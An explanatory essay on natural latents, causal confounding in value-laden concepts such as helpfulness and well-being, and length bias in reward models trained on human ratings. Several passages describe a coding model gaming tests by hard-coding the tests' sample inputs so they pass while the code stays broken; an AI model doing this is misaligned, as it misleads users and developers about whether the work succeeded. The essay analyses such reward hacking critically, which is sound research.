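Many everyday concepts may track patterns that any good modeller would find. Wentworth's example is the concept of a tree. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that examining one tree provides information about others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole association between the two parts.

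Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. She has this guarantee if and only if Λ is a *natural latent*, which means that it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

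The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring the gas at either end gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules at one end provides almost no information about the motion at the other. The bias of a die is also approximately a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, but not over two single rolls, because one roll provides very little information about the bias.

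Bob's latent variable accounts for the whole association between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain all the information they share. If each part alone determines Λ, then Λ is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it too. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ accounts for its own association with X₂. He can also use X₂. Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if each part alone determines it.

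The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch almost determines which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

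Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires that each part determine the same quantity and that the parts be independent once its value is known. Even when one does exist, a match between two models may not be what the person wanted. Suppose a farmer believes that angry ghosts ruin the crops in two valleys in the same years, and a meteorologist attributes the failures to drought. They agree on how often the harvests fail together, either harvest shows whether the year was bad, and nothing else links the two valleys. The ghosts' anger then meets both conditions, so it must be a function of the meteorologist's drought variable.

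"Keep the ghosts calm" would therefore translate as "prevent drought". That might satisfy a farmer who cares about food, but not one who cares about the ancestors. The farmer also expects incense to calm the ghosts, but incense does not prevent drought, so the two variables match in the observations but respond differently to an intervention. Since the theorem assumes agreement only about observations, a natural latent is only a candidate for the variable a designer has in mind, and experiments are still needed to check that it behaves as the designer expects.

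### From gases to values

Work since the theorem has mostly examined how far these ideas extend. Lorell (2025) reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found a mistake in an earlier result about natural latents, and offered a new proof that uses a different measure of approximation error. In *The Plan* (2025), their yearly research update, Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a foothold on the problem and list what is missing. The theory indicates which variables a high-level description needs, but provides little information about the laws that connect them. This is a large gap for a causal model, because those laws are its equations.

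A related theory by Sam Eisenstat covers whole systems of latent variables. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The best arrangement minimizes the text the clerks must fetch, which encourages putting information that several questions need in shared notebooks. Eisenstat proved that if two people organize the same material efficiently, they can approximately translate their variables into each other's. However, both must start from the same "given" variables, and Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame.

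The post *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a list of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but does not yet show that any of them is a natural latent. In the comments, one reader suggested adding chairs, but worried that all they have in common is that people can sit on them. Another proposed honesty, and asked whether a person who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest to the ants. A third replied that "honesty" includes a judgement that the behaviour is good, which is a separate difficulty.

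A follow-up by the same writer, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), calls the requirements for natural latents stringent and emphasizes that latent variables are relative to an environment. Language models have mostly observed text written by people, not the physical world. They may therefore share a human concept because it helps to predict human writing, even if it corresponds to nothing else, as is presumably the case with "ghost."

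*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a rival explanation for shared concepts. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because they evolved under similar pressures, and AI systems may likewise share human concepts because they learn from similar data under similar constraints. The agreement could then break down when conditions change. For example, ordinary image classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions matched human vision much better, so the shared concept depended partly on how the classifier was designed. The post leaves open whether AI systems' concept of "good" is equally fragile.

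The classifiers are evidence that agreement on ordinary cases does not establish a shared variable. They do not count against the theorem, which applies only where its conditions hold. There are good reasons to think those conditions hold for concepts such as temperature, but nobody has yet shown that they hold for the concepts people usually use to state their values.

### Confounding in the designer's vocabulary

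When designers say that a proxy was confounded with a goal, they usually use their own term for the goal. If the term refers to an unobserved variable in the environment, such as a stranger's happiness, the claim may be literally true, but testing it requires an independent way to measure that variable. If the term refers to a function of several variables, as "depression" may, any confounding has to be among those variables. If it refers to nothing in the environment, the claim can be true only within the designer's model.

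The family with the ancestral ghosts can illustrate the last case. Suppose its members train a household robot by rating, each evening, how happy the ghosts seem. The robot lights incense only on festival days during training, and the ratings are higher on those days because visiting relatives put everyone in a good mood. The robot later starts to light incense every day, and the family says that incense was confounded with the ghosts' happiness. In the family's model, this is a perfectly good explanation, since festivals please the ghosts and also lead to incense. In a model of the environment, the only confounding is between the incense and the ratings:

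incense ← festival → rating

The family could test this by lighting incense on randomly chosen days and comparing the ratings. If incense made no difference, they would know that the robot had learned a useless way to raise its score, but they would have learned nothing about what pleases the ghosts.

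## Being helpful: a variable defined by a value judgement

Developers of language-model assistants usually want them to be helpful. Helpfulness refers to something real, since some answers fix a user's program and others don't. But deciding which answers count as helpful takes a judgement about what is good for the user, and two people can agree on every fact about a conversation and still disagree about whether the assistant helped. The causal claim that a proxy was "confounded with helpfulness" therefore includes a value judgement.

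### One developer's definition

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, announced a new constitution for them in January 2026. Its short summary equates being genuinely helpful with benefiting users and "operators", the businesses that build products on Claude. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, give a fuller account. They reject the idea that helpfulness is just following instructions or pleasing the user, and list five things to which a helpful model pays attention:

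- **Immediate desires.** The model should take a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from.
- **Final goals.** Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should mention other bugs it notices.
- **Background desiderata.** These are standards the user might never think to state, such as staying in the same programming language.
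- **Autonomy.** A user may insist on a repair that the model thinks unwise. The model can voice its concerns but should attempt the repair.
- **Wellbeing.** The user's long-term flourishing matters as well as their immediate interests.

The model has to find the most plausible interpretation of what people want and balance the five considerations, with no formula for combining them. Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining how a thoughtful senior employee of the company would react to an answer, but as an aid to judgement rather than a rule.

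One of their examples is the request "edit my code so the tests don't fail". A model could add lines that recognize the tests' sample inputs and return the expected results, so that every test passes while the code stays broken. This does what the user literally asked but defeats the request's probable purpose. Askell and Carlsmith say the model should assume that the user wants working code, unless the user has said that only the tests matter, and should tell the user if it can't find a good general solution.

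Other requests are harder to settle. Askell and Carlsmith accept that someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but they make an exception for people who have said they want to improve their skills. Suppose a student who has said this asks for a finished function an hour before a deadline. Her immediate desire and autonomy favour giving her the function, while her long-term interests may favour a hint that lets her write it herself. Two people who accept all five components could disagree about whether giving her the function is helpful because they weigh the components differently.

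The short summary and the fuller account also suggest different tests of success, because benefiting someone is an outcome and paying attention to their needs is a way of acting. If the model gives a careful, correct answer that the user never reads, the model has acted helpfully but has not benefited anyone.

### When people dispute what a variable consists of

In the cholesterol example, everyone agrees that the total consists of HDL and LDL, and the only ambiguity is how to reach a given level. Dong describes a different problem, in which people disagree about what the variable consists of. Suppose X consists of A, B and C on one plausible understanding, but only A and B on another. An ideal intervention on X sets three variables on the first understanding and two on the second. If C has a large effect on Y, the effect of X on Y has no definite size. More data about A, B and C would not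 necessarily help, because the dispute is about what X is.

Dong's main example is race. Imagine an intervention that changes a girl's race, in order to find out how race affects her later income. What the experimenter has to change depends on what race is:

- If race is biological, the experimenter has to change her genes. But there is probably no set of gene variants that marks out any one race, and changing different sets could have different effects.
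- If belonging to a race includes a certain cultural upbringing, her upbringing has to change too.
- If race is a matter of ancestry by definition, the experimenter has to change her ancestors' race as well. Otherwise, the intervention simply cuts the arrow from their race to hers.

Dong does not choose between these views, but concludes that researchers should not use race as a cause unless they provide a way to reduce the ambiguity. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi tried to do so by imagining a society in which two racial groups are alike in education, experience and every other possible cause of wages. He argued that if one group is still much less likely to get well-paid jobs, race must be the reason. Dong replies that racial groups in real societies differ in many ways, which is why race is hard to define. The variable in the imaginary society may not be the one people wanted to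 study.

The same problem arises if researchers want to measure the effect of helpful answers on students' results in a later exam taken without an assistant. One researcher counts an answer as helpful if it gives students what they asked for, so do(helpful = yes) means supplying finished functions. Another also requires that the answer serve the students' long-term interests, so the same intervention means supplying hints. If 50 percent of students pass after receiving finished functions and 70 percent pass after receiving hints, the researchers will report different pass rates for "helpful answers" even if neither makes an experimental error.

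They could avoid the dispute by studying only requests on which all the components agree, such as a traveller's request to translate a street sign. Helpfulness would then be fairly well defined, but the results might reveal little about the students. As with Marcellesi's society, the restriction removes the cases that made the question interesting. A proxy and a goal diverge in unusual cases, where people are especially likely to disagree about what would be helpful.

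A developer can also stipulate a definition of helpfulness for use in training. This gives experimenters a definite variable, though critics may object that the variable is not helpfulness.

### Causal claims that contain value judgements

Many sciences use variables of this kind. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a claim *mixed* if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation.
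2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. (Prudential judgements concern what is good for a person.)

One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can test it with evidence such as stress hormones, moods and answers to questionnaires, but they first need a view of what well-being is. Psychologists mostly use three: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life, and good functioning, which includes competence and close relationships.

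The choice of definition can change the result. Alexandrova cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether income improves well-being therefore has a clear answer only once well-being is defined.

A definition can even settle the result in advance. Alexandrova imagines a researcher who believes that only virtuous people can flourish and builds a test of morality into her measure of well-being. The researcher will find that a community of sociopaths has low well-being. In causal modelling terms, the link between vice and low well-being is definitional, so the finding is no evidence that vice harms people. Similarly, if a developer's guidelines defined helpful answers as polite ones, it would be true by definition that politeness makes answers more helpful.

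The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested how scientists might keep such judgements out of their work. He distinguished *appraising* something, which involves endorsing an ideal, from *estimating* how far it has the features the ideal describes. Scientists who wanted only to estimate could turn each mixed claim into a conditional, such as "if well-being is good functioning, then happiness can impede it", and investigate that without endorsing the definition.

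Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to study. The members of a community disagree about well-being, so scientists can't adopt the community's view. They can't study every theory either, because there are too many, including the theory that well-being is knowledge of God. Leaving the choice to philosophers or the public would waste what scientists have learned about values from studying facts. Developmental psychologists, for instance, consider attachment crucial to children's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

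She would rather keep mixed claims and guard against two dangers. *Imposition* means using a conception of well-being that the people under study have good reason to reject, and *inattention* means failing to notice that one has made a value judgement. She proposes that scientists state their value judgements openly and check whether a result holds under rival definitions. If it does not, the people affected should help choose the definition. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something similar when it consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 about how to measure national well-being. The resulting measure included both life satisfaction and life expectancy.

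Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that scientists lose nothing by using conditionals. They can still adopt the definition that most people accept, report how many people accept it, or pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet. If philosophers or elected officials choose the definitions, they should consult scientists who know more. Conditionals also address both dangers, because they state the definition without presenting it as the correct one. Peters adds that defining terms might come before science, in which case mixed claims do not show that science itself depends on values.

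Despite their disagreement, Alexandrova and Peters both accept that researchers can test a causal claim about well-being once they have fixed a definition. An evaluative definition therefore doesn't disqualify a variable. The same should hold for helpfulness, and Peters's conditionals are a good way to state claims about proxies, such as "if being helpful means supplying working code, then a given proxy was confounded with it." Alexandrova's objection has more force when developers train a model. A scientist can publish one conditional for each definition, but a developer has to choose which answers to reward, and that choice shapes the answers users get.

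### Whether evaluative properties cause anything

"Long commutes lower well-being" could be a useful claim even if goodness itself has no causes or effects. Alexandrova leaves open whether it has any. Some readers may think that poverty, a partly evaluative notion, literally causes heart disease, while others may see that claim as a convenient way of speaking.

Philosophers who study the nature of morality have debated the question directly. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon defended what is known as the argument from moral causation:

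1. Moral properties play causal roles in the natural world.
2. Only natural properties can play such roles.
3. Therefore, moral properties are natural properties.

The British Post Office's treatment of its branch managers seems to support the first premise. Over two decades, the Post Office accused hundreds of managers of theft, fraud and false accounting because of errors in its own software. Some went to prison. The public was outraged when the story became widely known, and it seems right to say that the injustice caused the outrage.

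Critics argue that the best defence of the second premise undermines the first. The defence starts from the idea that any natural event with a cause has a sufficient natural cause. Events rarely have two separate sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad both fire fatal shots. A property that regularly causes natural events must therefore be natural, or there would be nothing left for it to cause. But by the same reasoning, if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, injustice can't regularly cause physical events unless it is itself a physical property, which is hard to believe.

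Sturgeon's defenders could answer that injustice does not compete with the physical causes. Either member of the firing squad could have fired without the other, but the Post Office could not have done exactly what it did, in exactly those circumstances, without treating the managers unjustly. This answer saves injustice from exclusion, but it gives up the principle that supported the second premise. It also doesn't show that injustice causes anything, because a property could always accompany certain facts and still have no effects of its own. Perhaps injustice explains things without causing them. For example, it explains why the Post Office owes the managers compensation and why outrage was a fitting response, and neither explanation has to be causal.

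An experimenter who studies helpfulness can often avoid this dispute. Suppose an assistant repairs a user's program, and the user then renews a subscription. The repair presumably contributed to the renewal. Philosophers may disagree about whether the goodness of the repair also contributed, but an experimenter can define a helpful answer by a list of features, such as working code in the user's programming language. The value judgement determines which features go on the list, and the experimenter sets those features. Likewise, researchers who define well-being as life satisfaction can study the causes of life satisfaction whether or not goodness has causal powers.

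The dispute does matter for anyone who thinks helpfulness is something beyond all such features. If an answer's features and circumstances guarantee that it is helpful, nobody can change its helpfulness without changing them.

### When the outcome is part of the definition

A harder problem arises if helping a user partly consists in the user being better off, as Anthropic's summary suggests. Helpfulness and user benefit would then fail the test of independent fixability, because nobody could make an answer helpful while leaving the user no better off. "Helpful answers benefit users" would be true by definition.

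Philosophers of mind face the same difficulty. According to *role functionalism*, an influential view in cognitive science, a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes. In a simplified version, to be in pain is to be in some state that results from tissue damage and causes avoidance behaviour, such as pulling one's hand away. In humans, the standard example of such a state is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Other creatures could be in pain because of quite different states.

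Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, argues that properties defined in this way cannot pass Woodward's tests for causes. The argument from independent fixability has four steps:

1. Pain can cause avoidance behaviour only if an experimenter could, in principle, set pain to "yes" and avoidance behaviour to "no".
2. By definition, a state is pain only if it causes avoidance behaviour, so that combination is impossible.
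3. Pain therefore cannot cause avoidance behaviour.
4. But pain is by definition a state that causes avoidance behaviour, which is a contradiction.

Defining pain as something that causes avoidance behaviour only with a certain probability does not solve the problem. The experimenter would then have to produce pain without that probability of avoidance, which the new definition also rules out.

C-fibre firing does not have this problem. A surgeon could cut the connection between the fibres and the nerves that move the hand, and the fibres would then fire without any avoidance behaviour. The state that plays the role of pain can therefore be a cause, even if the property of having *some* state that plays the role cannot.

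Woodward's other test is whether a high-level variable makes its lower-level details irrelevant to the effect. Temperature passes because a gas at a given temperature produces the same thermometer reading however the energy is distributed among its molecules. Rellihan argues that pain fails, because nobody could replace a human's C-fibres with the corresponding part of a cyborg and expect the hand to move. Helpfulness is likely to fail for many effects too, because a repaired program and a comforting message can both be helpful, but only the repair stops the program from crashing.

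Most people are more confident that pain makes them pull their hands away than of any principle for choosing variables. If requiring variables to be independently fixable implies that pain has no such effect, this may be a reason to reject or weaken the requirement, at least for properties that people define by their effects. Rellihan does not decide between functionalism and Woodward's theory of causation, but leans towards blaming functionalism, since properties such as temperature and colour pass both tests. Someone who uses the requirement to exclude helpfulness should be prepared to exclude pain for the same reason.

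An experimenter does not have to resolve this to study an assistant. The content of an answer and the user's later situation can have separate variables, just as C-fibre firing and avoidance behaviour can. An assistant can give the same answer to a user who has time to read it and to one who has already solved the problem. Whether correct answers benefit users is then an ordinary empirical question. But neither variable means quite the same as "helpful" in the summary, which includes both giving the help and its success.

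The overlap also affects only certain pairs of variables. Even if the definition of being helped includes being better off, it doesn't include recommending the assistant to a friend. Researchers could therefore ask whether helping users leads them to recommend the assistant, provided that different ways of helping have similar effects on recommendations.

### Three ways to model helpfulness

Suppose developers train a model to write code and reward it when the code passes the tests. The model later adds lines that recognize the sample inputs. Someone explains this by saying that passing the tests was confounded with being helpful. Whether that is true depends on how helpfulness is represented in the causal model.

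It could be a single variable with the values "yes" and "no". If an answer is helpful when the user's program runs without errors the following week, the claim is literally true:

tests pass ← code is correct → program runs without errors

For example, suppose that the code is correct in 80 percent of cases, and that the tests pass for all the correct code and a tenth of the faulty code. Suppose also that correct code always runs without errors and faulty code never does. Then:

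P(runs without errors | tests pass) = 0.80 / 0.82 ≈ 0.98

P(runs without errors | do(tests pass)) = 0.80

The intervention here is to add lines that recognize the sample inputs, which makes the tests pass without changing how the rest of the code works. In ordinary training data, passing the tests is a good sign that the code helps the user, but forcing the tests to pass in this way doesn't help the user.

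Instead, an answer might count as helpful when it does literally what the user asked. If the user asked for the tests to pass, then passing the tests and being helpful are the same thing, so they cannot be confounded and the model has not failed. If people dispute which definition is right, the claim that the two are confounded is neither true nor false until someone chooses a definition.

The modeller could also split helpfulness into separate variables for the literal request, the correctness of the code, the user's choice of programming language, and what the user learns. The graph then has no variable for helpfulness itself, and the original claim becomes several: passing the tests was confounded with the program's later performance, was identical to fulfilling the literal request, and may have had nothing to do with how much the user learned. Experimenters can test these claims without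 agreeing on what helpfulness is. But they can't say whether the proxy was confounded with helpfulness as a whole, because that depends on how much each component matters.

The components are also harder to separate than HDL and LDL. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to interpret a request in light of why the user probably made it, so an immediate desire is not fully separate from a final goal. An experimenter would have to define the components more narrowly than the constitution does, for instance by using the exact words of the request.

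The remaining option is to treat helpfulness as a verdict on a whole conversation. This is closest to Askell and Carlsmith's account, which relies on an overall judgement. A hint may be helpful if the student takes it up, but merely annoying if she has already asked twice for the finished function. Helpfulness, like visiting the spheres in order, can't be judged from a single moment. But the sphere game has a written rule that can be used to update a memory variable, and nobody has written such a rule for helpfulness.

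An experimenter could set the verdict to "helpful" only by changing the conversation, which could be done in countless ways, or by persuading the judge to say "helpful" about the same conversation. Persuading the judge changes an opinion, not how good the conversation was. A proxy can be confounded with that opinion. For example, if easy tasks make the tests pass and also put the judge in a good mood, task difficulty is a common cause of the test results and the judge's opinion. But this confounding concerns the judge's ratings, which are ordinary variables with their own causes.

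If helpfulness is the verdict that a conversation deserves, "the proxy was confounded with helpfulness" can only mean that, in the training data, conversations in which the tests passed usually also deserved a good verdict. This could be true even if passing the tests and deserving a good verdict had no common cause. To correct the model, developers would need conversations in which the tests pass but the user is still badly served, and a judge who can recognize them.

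## Longer answers and helpfulness ratings: testing one attribute at a time

Developers who have no written rule for helpfulness can still train an assistant on people's ratings of its answers. Raters often prefer longer answers, so the assistant may learn to be long-winded. Researchers commonly describe this as length being confounded with helpfulness.

### From ratings to rewards

Training on ratings is preference-based reward learning, which Tien and colleagues applied to robots. Here a rater picks the better of two answers, y and y′, to a prompt x. The learned reward function is called a *reward model*, a network r that scores answers so as to predict such choices, and the language model learns to write answers that earn high scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the standard formula:

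P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent.

A rating is an ordinary variable even if helpfulness is not. Its causes include the two texts and the rater's knowledge and patience, and its effects include a change in the reward model. The reward model's score can also be a variable, and it is easier to study than a person's rating because researchers can submit any text and see its score.

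*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from training on ratings. The paper calls this a "length-confound".

### Rewriting answers twice

The simplest way to measure how a reward model responds to length is to subtract the average score of short answers from that of long ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this the naive method in *RATE*. It mixes the effect of length with the effects of whatever else tends to accompany length in the data, whereas they want to know how much the score would change if an answer became longer but nothing else about it changed.

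Since no dataset contains both versions of an answer, they have the language model GPT-4o write the missing one, with an instruction to change the length and nothing else. GPT-4o does not fully comply. It also corrects typos and tidies the formatting, and a comparison between the original and the rewrite would credit length with those improvements. The method therefore rewrites each answer twice:

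1. GPT-4o lengthens a short answer.
2. GPT-4o shortens the result again.
3. The researchers subtract the score of the shortened version from the score of the lengthened one, ignoring the original.
4. For answers that were long to begin with, GPT-4o shortens first and then lengthens, and the researchers again subtract the short version's score from the long one's.
5. They average the differences.

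Both versions in each comparison are GPT-4o's work, so both have the corrected typos, and the effect of the corrections cancels out.

One answer in their data, about the history of shooting games, began without capital letters and scored 0.117. The lengthened version scored 0.155 and the version shortened again scored 0.147. A single rewrite would suggest that length added 0.038, but the second rewrite reduces this to about 0.007. Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from this dataset, four long and four short. Applying the three methods to those eight gives:

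| Comparison | Apparent effect of length on the score |
|---|---|
| Long originals with short originals | 0.014 |
| Originals with their rewrites | 0.019 |
| Rewrites with second rewrites | 0.002 |

Eight answers are too few to determine the size of the effect, but in the full results, the naive method also gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did across several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

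They also tested the method where they knew the right answer, since a film review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that made it begin with a consonant also corrected its typos, and scored −5.6. GPT-4o then made that version begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, whereas double rewriting, which compares the two rewrites, gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the double-rewriting estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the other two methods became less accurate.

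The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute under study. Changes to typos plausibly meet both conditions, but changes to facts may not. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops them when it shortens one, these changes do not cancel, so the measured effect of length includes the effect of the facts.

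### Preference learning as causal inference

Rewriting studies a finished reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply causal inference to the ratings themselves. They treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with the pair of answers as the treatment and the prompt as a possible confounder. To predict choices between texts that nobody has rated, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start from three assumptions:

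- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the rater would make if shown that prompt and those answers.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing unobserved influences both which texts a rater sees and which answers the rater prefers.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

Positivity can't realistically hold for whole texts, because almost every possible text is missing from any dataset. The researchers instead assume that a limited number of features, such as correctness and tone, determine the reward, and that every combination of those features can occur.

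Unconfoundedness fails easily when raters write their own prompts. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about specialized topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do:

jargon in the answers ← rater's expertise → preference for jargon

This is literal confounding, and assigning prompts to raters at random would remove it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a related problem with ratings from two groups, one judging whether answers were helpful and the other whether they were harmless. When each group rated only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models did badly on the combinations of group and prompt type missing from the training data, with accuracy just below 55 percent. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of these combinations, and improved further with a network designed to keep information about the prompt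 type out of its scores for the answers. The objective here is a commanded goal because it is an instruction to the rater, and researchers can vary it while keeping the texts the same.

They also tested what happens when two good qualities nearly always occur together. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters following instructions, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent on new examples of the same kind, but from 64.5 to 57.8 percent on examples where the two qualities tended to diverge. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the problem is realistic. But the researchers knew which reward was correct only because they had written the formula.

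### Two ways to add sixty words

Suppose someone asks how to remove mould from bathroom tiles with bleach, and an assistant gives a correct answer in 40 words. One editor adds 60 words that restate the question, say that mould is common and wish the reader luck. Another adds 60 words explaining that bleach gives off poisonous gas when mixed with certain other cleaners, so the reader should rinse those off first and open a window.

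Both editors have carried out do(length = 100 words), but the padded answer is slightly worse than the original, while the one with the warning is much better. Setting the length is therefore an ambiguous manipulation with respect to the answer's worth, as setting total cholesterol can be with respect to heart disease.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when asked for detail beat its ordinary answers, which beat its concise ones. But ordinary answers tended to beat copies of themselves repeated three times, as well as answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, so the results may not hold for human raters.

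The instruction to lengthen an answer and change nothing else does not specify what the extra words should be. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this instruction with double rewriting and compared four reward models with people. On average, the reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 percent of the time, but the majority of human raters preferred it only 33.7 percent of the time. So even if length has a small average effect on scores, reward models can score the longer answer higher much more often than people prefer it.

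However, the longer versions may have added information as well as padding. In the paper's sample pair, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one is pompous, but it also specifies at least 30 minutes of exercise a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. The percentages therefore reflect whatever mix of padding and information the rewriter added.

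### Three reasons why longer answers get higher ratings

Suppose that hard questions draw long answers, and that whoever writes the answers also takes more care over hard questions. Difficulty is then a common cause of length and ratings:

length ← difficulty → care → rating

If raters score answers one at a time, an analyst can remove the confounding from question difficulty by comparing answers to equally difficult questions. This isn't necessary when raters choose between two answers to the same question, because the difficulty is already the same for both. Other common causes may remain. For example, a more capable model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate. Comparing answers from the same model would help reduce this confounding.

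Correcting for length can go wrong if the method ignores which question each answer responds to. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published method that removes the overall association between length and score. It reduced the average strength of the correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four leading reward models then gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

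Length can also raise the rating directly, for instance when a hurried rater takes a long answer as a sign of effort:

length → rating

This is a real effect of length on the rating, so adjusting for difficulty leaves it in place. It can be corrected by measuring the effect with padded answers and subtracting it, or by retraining the reward model on examples in which the padded answer is rated worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their models on pairs in which the worse answer had been lengthened. The models then chose the longer version 15.2 percentage points less often, which brought them closer to the human rate. But their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error, so retraining did not clearly make them better at identifying which long answers should be preferred.

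The remaining relation is an overlap between part and whole. A complete answer to the question about bleach includes the warning, and the words of the warning are part of the answer's length:

length = needed words + padding

No adjustment can remove this overlap. An editor who adds the warning and keeps the answer at 40 words has to delete something else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that answers are rarely both complete and succinct, and treat this as a lack of variation in the data. More data would help if such answers were only rare. But if the shortest complete answer takes 60 words, no 20-word answer can be complete, so length and completeness are not independently fixable.

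Comparing answers of equal length avoids part of the difficulty by changing what is measured. Hu and colleagues built a benchmark that matches each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This is a fair way to test which model makes better use of a given number of words, but it does little to reward a model for recognizing that a question needs a longer answer.

Correcting ratings for length can remove too much. In an invented example, a rater gives 1 point for every sentence the user needs, plus 0.2 points for every sentence of any kind. A needed sentence therefore adds 1.2 points and a padding sentence adds 0.2. If half of the extra sentences in longer answers are needed, each extra sentence raises the score by an average of 0.7 points. Subtracting 0.7 points per extra sentence would remove not only the 0.2 points given for length but also the average of 0.5 points given for sentences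 the user needs.

| Correction | Net value of a needed sentence | Net value of a padding sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Subtract 0.7 per sentence | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Subtract 0.2 per sentence | 1.0 | 0 |

A developer who subtracts the whole association between length and rating halves the value of a needed sentence. The right correction is 0.2, the direct effect of length on the rater. To measure that effect, the developer would have to lengthen answers with padding alone, which would require someone to decide which sentences count as padding.

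### Whether the correction needs "true helpfulness"

To measure how a reward model's score changes when answers are lengthened in a particular way, a researcher needs only a definite rewriting procedure and the resulting scores. The measurement does not require a variable for helpfulness.

Calling the score's response to length a *bias* requires a standard for what the score should have been. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as giving high scores to long responses "regardless of the actual helpfulness", which assumes that responses have an actual level of helpfulness to compare with the score.

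Some causal models assume that an answer's length has no effect on its quality. The graph in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) includes length among the factors that do not causally influence the true reward. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the reward into a quality part and a part proportional to length, and penalizes length to make the reward model depend more on quality. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), human preference depends only on content, and statistical adjustment correctly finds that length has no effect. This shows that the adjustment works when content and length are separate variables, but not that they are separate in real answers.

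Lamparth and colleagues reject this assumption. They say length contributes directly to an answer's true reward by making the answer more comprehensive, and is also linked to the reward through other features, such as hedging and flattery. In their view, preference data alone cannot fully determine which features directly affect the true reward.

Their training experiment illustrates the harm of treating all length as waste. They trained a small language model with a reward model, subtracting points for every word fragment in its answers. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 fragments. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions also fell, from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice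 questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the harm.

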